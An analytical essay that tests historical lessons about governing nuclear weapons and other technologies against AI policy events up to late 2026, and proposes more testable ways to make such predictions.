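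Loke's other claim, that visible risks prompt self-governance, is harder to judge. The order of events is consistent with it, since the alarm of spring 2023 came shortly before the commitments of July. However, Loke's definition of self-governance leaves little room for government, and the companies made those commitments to the White House. The Frontier Model Forum fits the definition better. Self-governance also occurred when the risks were much less prominent. The Asilomar principles date from 2017, and Loke noted in 2021 that several companies had published guidelines. Greater alarm probably produced more specific promises, but Loke's claim was about how often such efforts occur.

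### How far behind the rivals are

Judged only by outcomes, Ord's claim would count as correct. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Eight days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller, but these rivals don't appear to be far apart.

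The claim was about leaks from a project as secure as Los Alamos, though, and AI companies have other ways to keep up with one another. They build on the same published research, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. To test the mechanism, a researcher would need to find a company that had guarded a major idea under tight security, then determine whether its rivals stole the idea or worked it out for themselves.

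"Only just behind" is also vague unless it is given in years. In Ord's own table of nuclear dates, the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States. It tested a bomb that used fusion one year after the United States, or three years after if only its first true fusion bomb, tested in 1955, counts. Any of these gaps might count as close for a weapons programme, but four years would be a very large lead in AI.

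Anthropic's six-week delay shows why the number matters. A delay of that length uses up about 70 percent of a two-month lead, the lower end of Ord's range for leaks, and about 6 percent of a two-year lead, the upper end. Amodei evidently thought Anthropic could spare six weeks, but which of these situations the company is in is not clear from the announcement.

### Norms, scientists and a short delay

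AI Impacts's main lesson, that social norms "can generate strong disincentives" against pursuing a technology, is too vague to test because a single example would make it true. The lesson about scientists is more specific because it applies early, while a field is small enough for a few prestigious people to decide what is acceptable. AI Impacts doubted at the time that this lesson would apply to AI, because AI already had a large body of research and many people had built careers on it. If the lesson failed for AI, a defender could say the field was already too mature, so testing it requires a younger technology.

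A strong norm against building dangerous AI does not seem to have appeared yet. AI Impacts offers a comparison from medicine. If Pfizer had defied medical ethics and infected volunteers with covid, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company. A company that trains a more capable model than its rivals have faces no similar threat. The Anthropic delay might be an early sign of a norm, but it was one company's decision, and its effect may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

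### The sceptics of an "IAEA for AI"

No government has tried to inspect AI the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, so Afina and Lewis's main claim remains untested. States might have held back because they accepted the technical objection, but they might equally have seen no need for inspections or been unwilling to let inspectors in.

Afina and Lewis's reason for the claim was that AI would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", which has proved partly right. In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models out of use for 19 days, which it could do because Anthropic had not published their weights. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. Afina and Lewis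 said open models would be especially hard to contain, and they were right about those. They were too pessimistic about closed models, although withdrawing a model does not stop rivals from building another with the same abilities.

Sceptics of the nuclear model also disagree about what is wrong with it. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, but think them unsuited to software. Wasil, writing in Lawfare in November 2024, argued that an AI agency would have to plan for the kinds of problems that nuclear and chemical inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. If engineers invent a reliable way to check chips, Afina and Lewis will be proved wrong, but Wasil's warning will still apply.

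Measures similar to the alternatives that Afina and Lewis preferred have been adopted. They wanted an international body modelled on the IPCC, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI. They also wanted oversight of new products like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. The 2026 order lets officials see models before release, although the FDA can also refuse approval. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with providing the basic structure of a workable regime but objects that it is not mandatory. The adoption of these recommendations is not evidence of whether they were good advice.

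### Bold proposals and a threat nobody has defined

Zaidi and Dafoe name two conditions that help radical proposals: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. Both were present in 1946, when the United States put forward the Baruch Plan.

Radical plans for AI have had prominent supporters. The UN Secretary-General and OpenAI's chief executive favoured something like the IAEA. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed that countries confine research on superintelligence to one secure joint laboratory, and Lawfare reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a similar idea. None of these plans has become official policy in the United States or China. This could be evidence against the lesson, but Zaidi and Dafoe could reply that there has been no rupture comparable to a world war. Nobody can settle the question because they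 set no threshold for either condition.

A testable version of the lesson might be that, within two years of an AI disaster that kills at least a thousand people, the United States or China will formally propose an international body with the power to inspect AI developers. The numbers are arbitrary, but they would let a critic declare the lesson wrong if the prediction failed.

Stewart's lesson has a similar fault. The words "is necessary" sound firm, but Stewart did not define collective action or the consensus it supposedly requires. The United States and China set up an incident channel in 2026 without publishing any shared account of what they fear. The channel contradicts the lesson if it counts as collective action without consensus. But both countries had accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm when they signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration in November 2023, and that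 could count as consensus. A careful scorer could therefore defend "contradicted", "borne out" or "untested".

The incident channel resembles a proposal in *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) to adapt the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restrained dangerous manoeuvres by their navies. Under the proposal, states would notify one another of AI incidents or of large training runs. Copying an agreement about behaviour makes sense if the technology itself can't be contained. But both crews know when two warships nearly collide, so neither government gains much by staying silent, whereas a state can hide an incident inside an AI laboratory. The channel will be shown to work only when one side uses it to report something that the other did not know.

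### Narrow limits on weapons

Scharre and Lamberth thought that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that states might limit particular uses. The clearest example so far is the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count a limit as a success only if it restrains what states do. The statement doesn't yet meet that standard, because neither country is known to have wanted AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After the 2026 summit, the US Treasury Secretary said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this did not appear in any written statement.

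The Geneva negotiations will be a better test, because Scharre and Lamberth make specific claims about which rules last. They say that simple bans tend to hold, while rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others tend to collapse in wartime, as the limits on submarines and on bombing from the air did. Rules for new weapons also fail when they depend on technical details. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. If governments adopt rules that permit some autonomous weapons and define the forbidden ones by technical features, this history suggests that the rules will not survive a major war between the states that signed them. A researcher could record that prediction now and have someone else judge later whether it was right.

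### What the cases missed

None of the eight lessons prepared readers for how the federal government took control. In Loke's pattern, a public body writes down rules that private groups have already worked out, but in June 2026 officials acted first and published little. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the order for relying on executive discretion and avoiding the usual rulemaking process. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner could not tell which models it covered. Technology companies had counted on the president to leave them alone, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

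Vermeer's history of encryption describes a precedent for this, in which the U.S. government used export rules to restrict products that its own industry wanted to sell. Researchers who concentrated on nuclear treaties had less reason to look at encryption.

The nuclear cases also suggested that governments act after a catastrophe. Klyman and Piliero described nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hoped that policymakers would not need a similar shock before regulating AI. Three American states have since passed AI laws without such a shock. That weakens the lesson for domestic law, but not for treaties, since governments have so far agreed only to talk, notify and draft.

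The first American laws on AI safety frameworks came from states, and this was not completely new either. In 1977, the rules on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went beyond the federal ones, but people who tell the Asilomar story usually leave them out.

### Choosing the lessons is case selection too

Two of the eight lessons were borne out, but this is not a success rate for historical research on AI, because choosing which lessons to score is a form of case selection and has the same problems. These eight are well known, in English, and mostly about weapons or American science. The events they are scored against are also mostly American, which favors Loke.

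Someone who knew the record could easily have picked a more flattering set of lessons from a single paper. One of Zaidi and Dafoe's nine main lessons is that secrecy "will play a central role" in debates about governing powerful technologies. They also listed AI's openness as a difference from nuclear technology, so the unpublished federal framework makes this look like a good prediction. Another lesson is that policymaking involves a lot of muddling through. Two reversals of federal policy in eighteen months fit that, but so does the history of most governments. Zaidi and Dafoe also advise readers to "look for officials near retirement or leaving office" as sponsors of idealistic policies, and Biden made the nuclear statement with Xi two months before leaving the presidency. If these three replaced three of the untested lessons, five of the eight would be borne out, and each score would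 still be defensible.

A fairer test would start with a complete list of the lessons in a set of studies, including the dull ones, and draw a random sample from it. Someone who had not followed AI policy would then decide, before seeing the record, which lessons were specific enough to score. It would be even better if authors ended each study with two or three predictions, each with a date and a probability. The UN experts' text is due by late 2028 and the first Illinois audits start the same year, so a case study published now could include a forecast about both.
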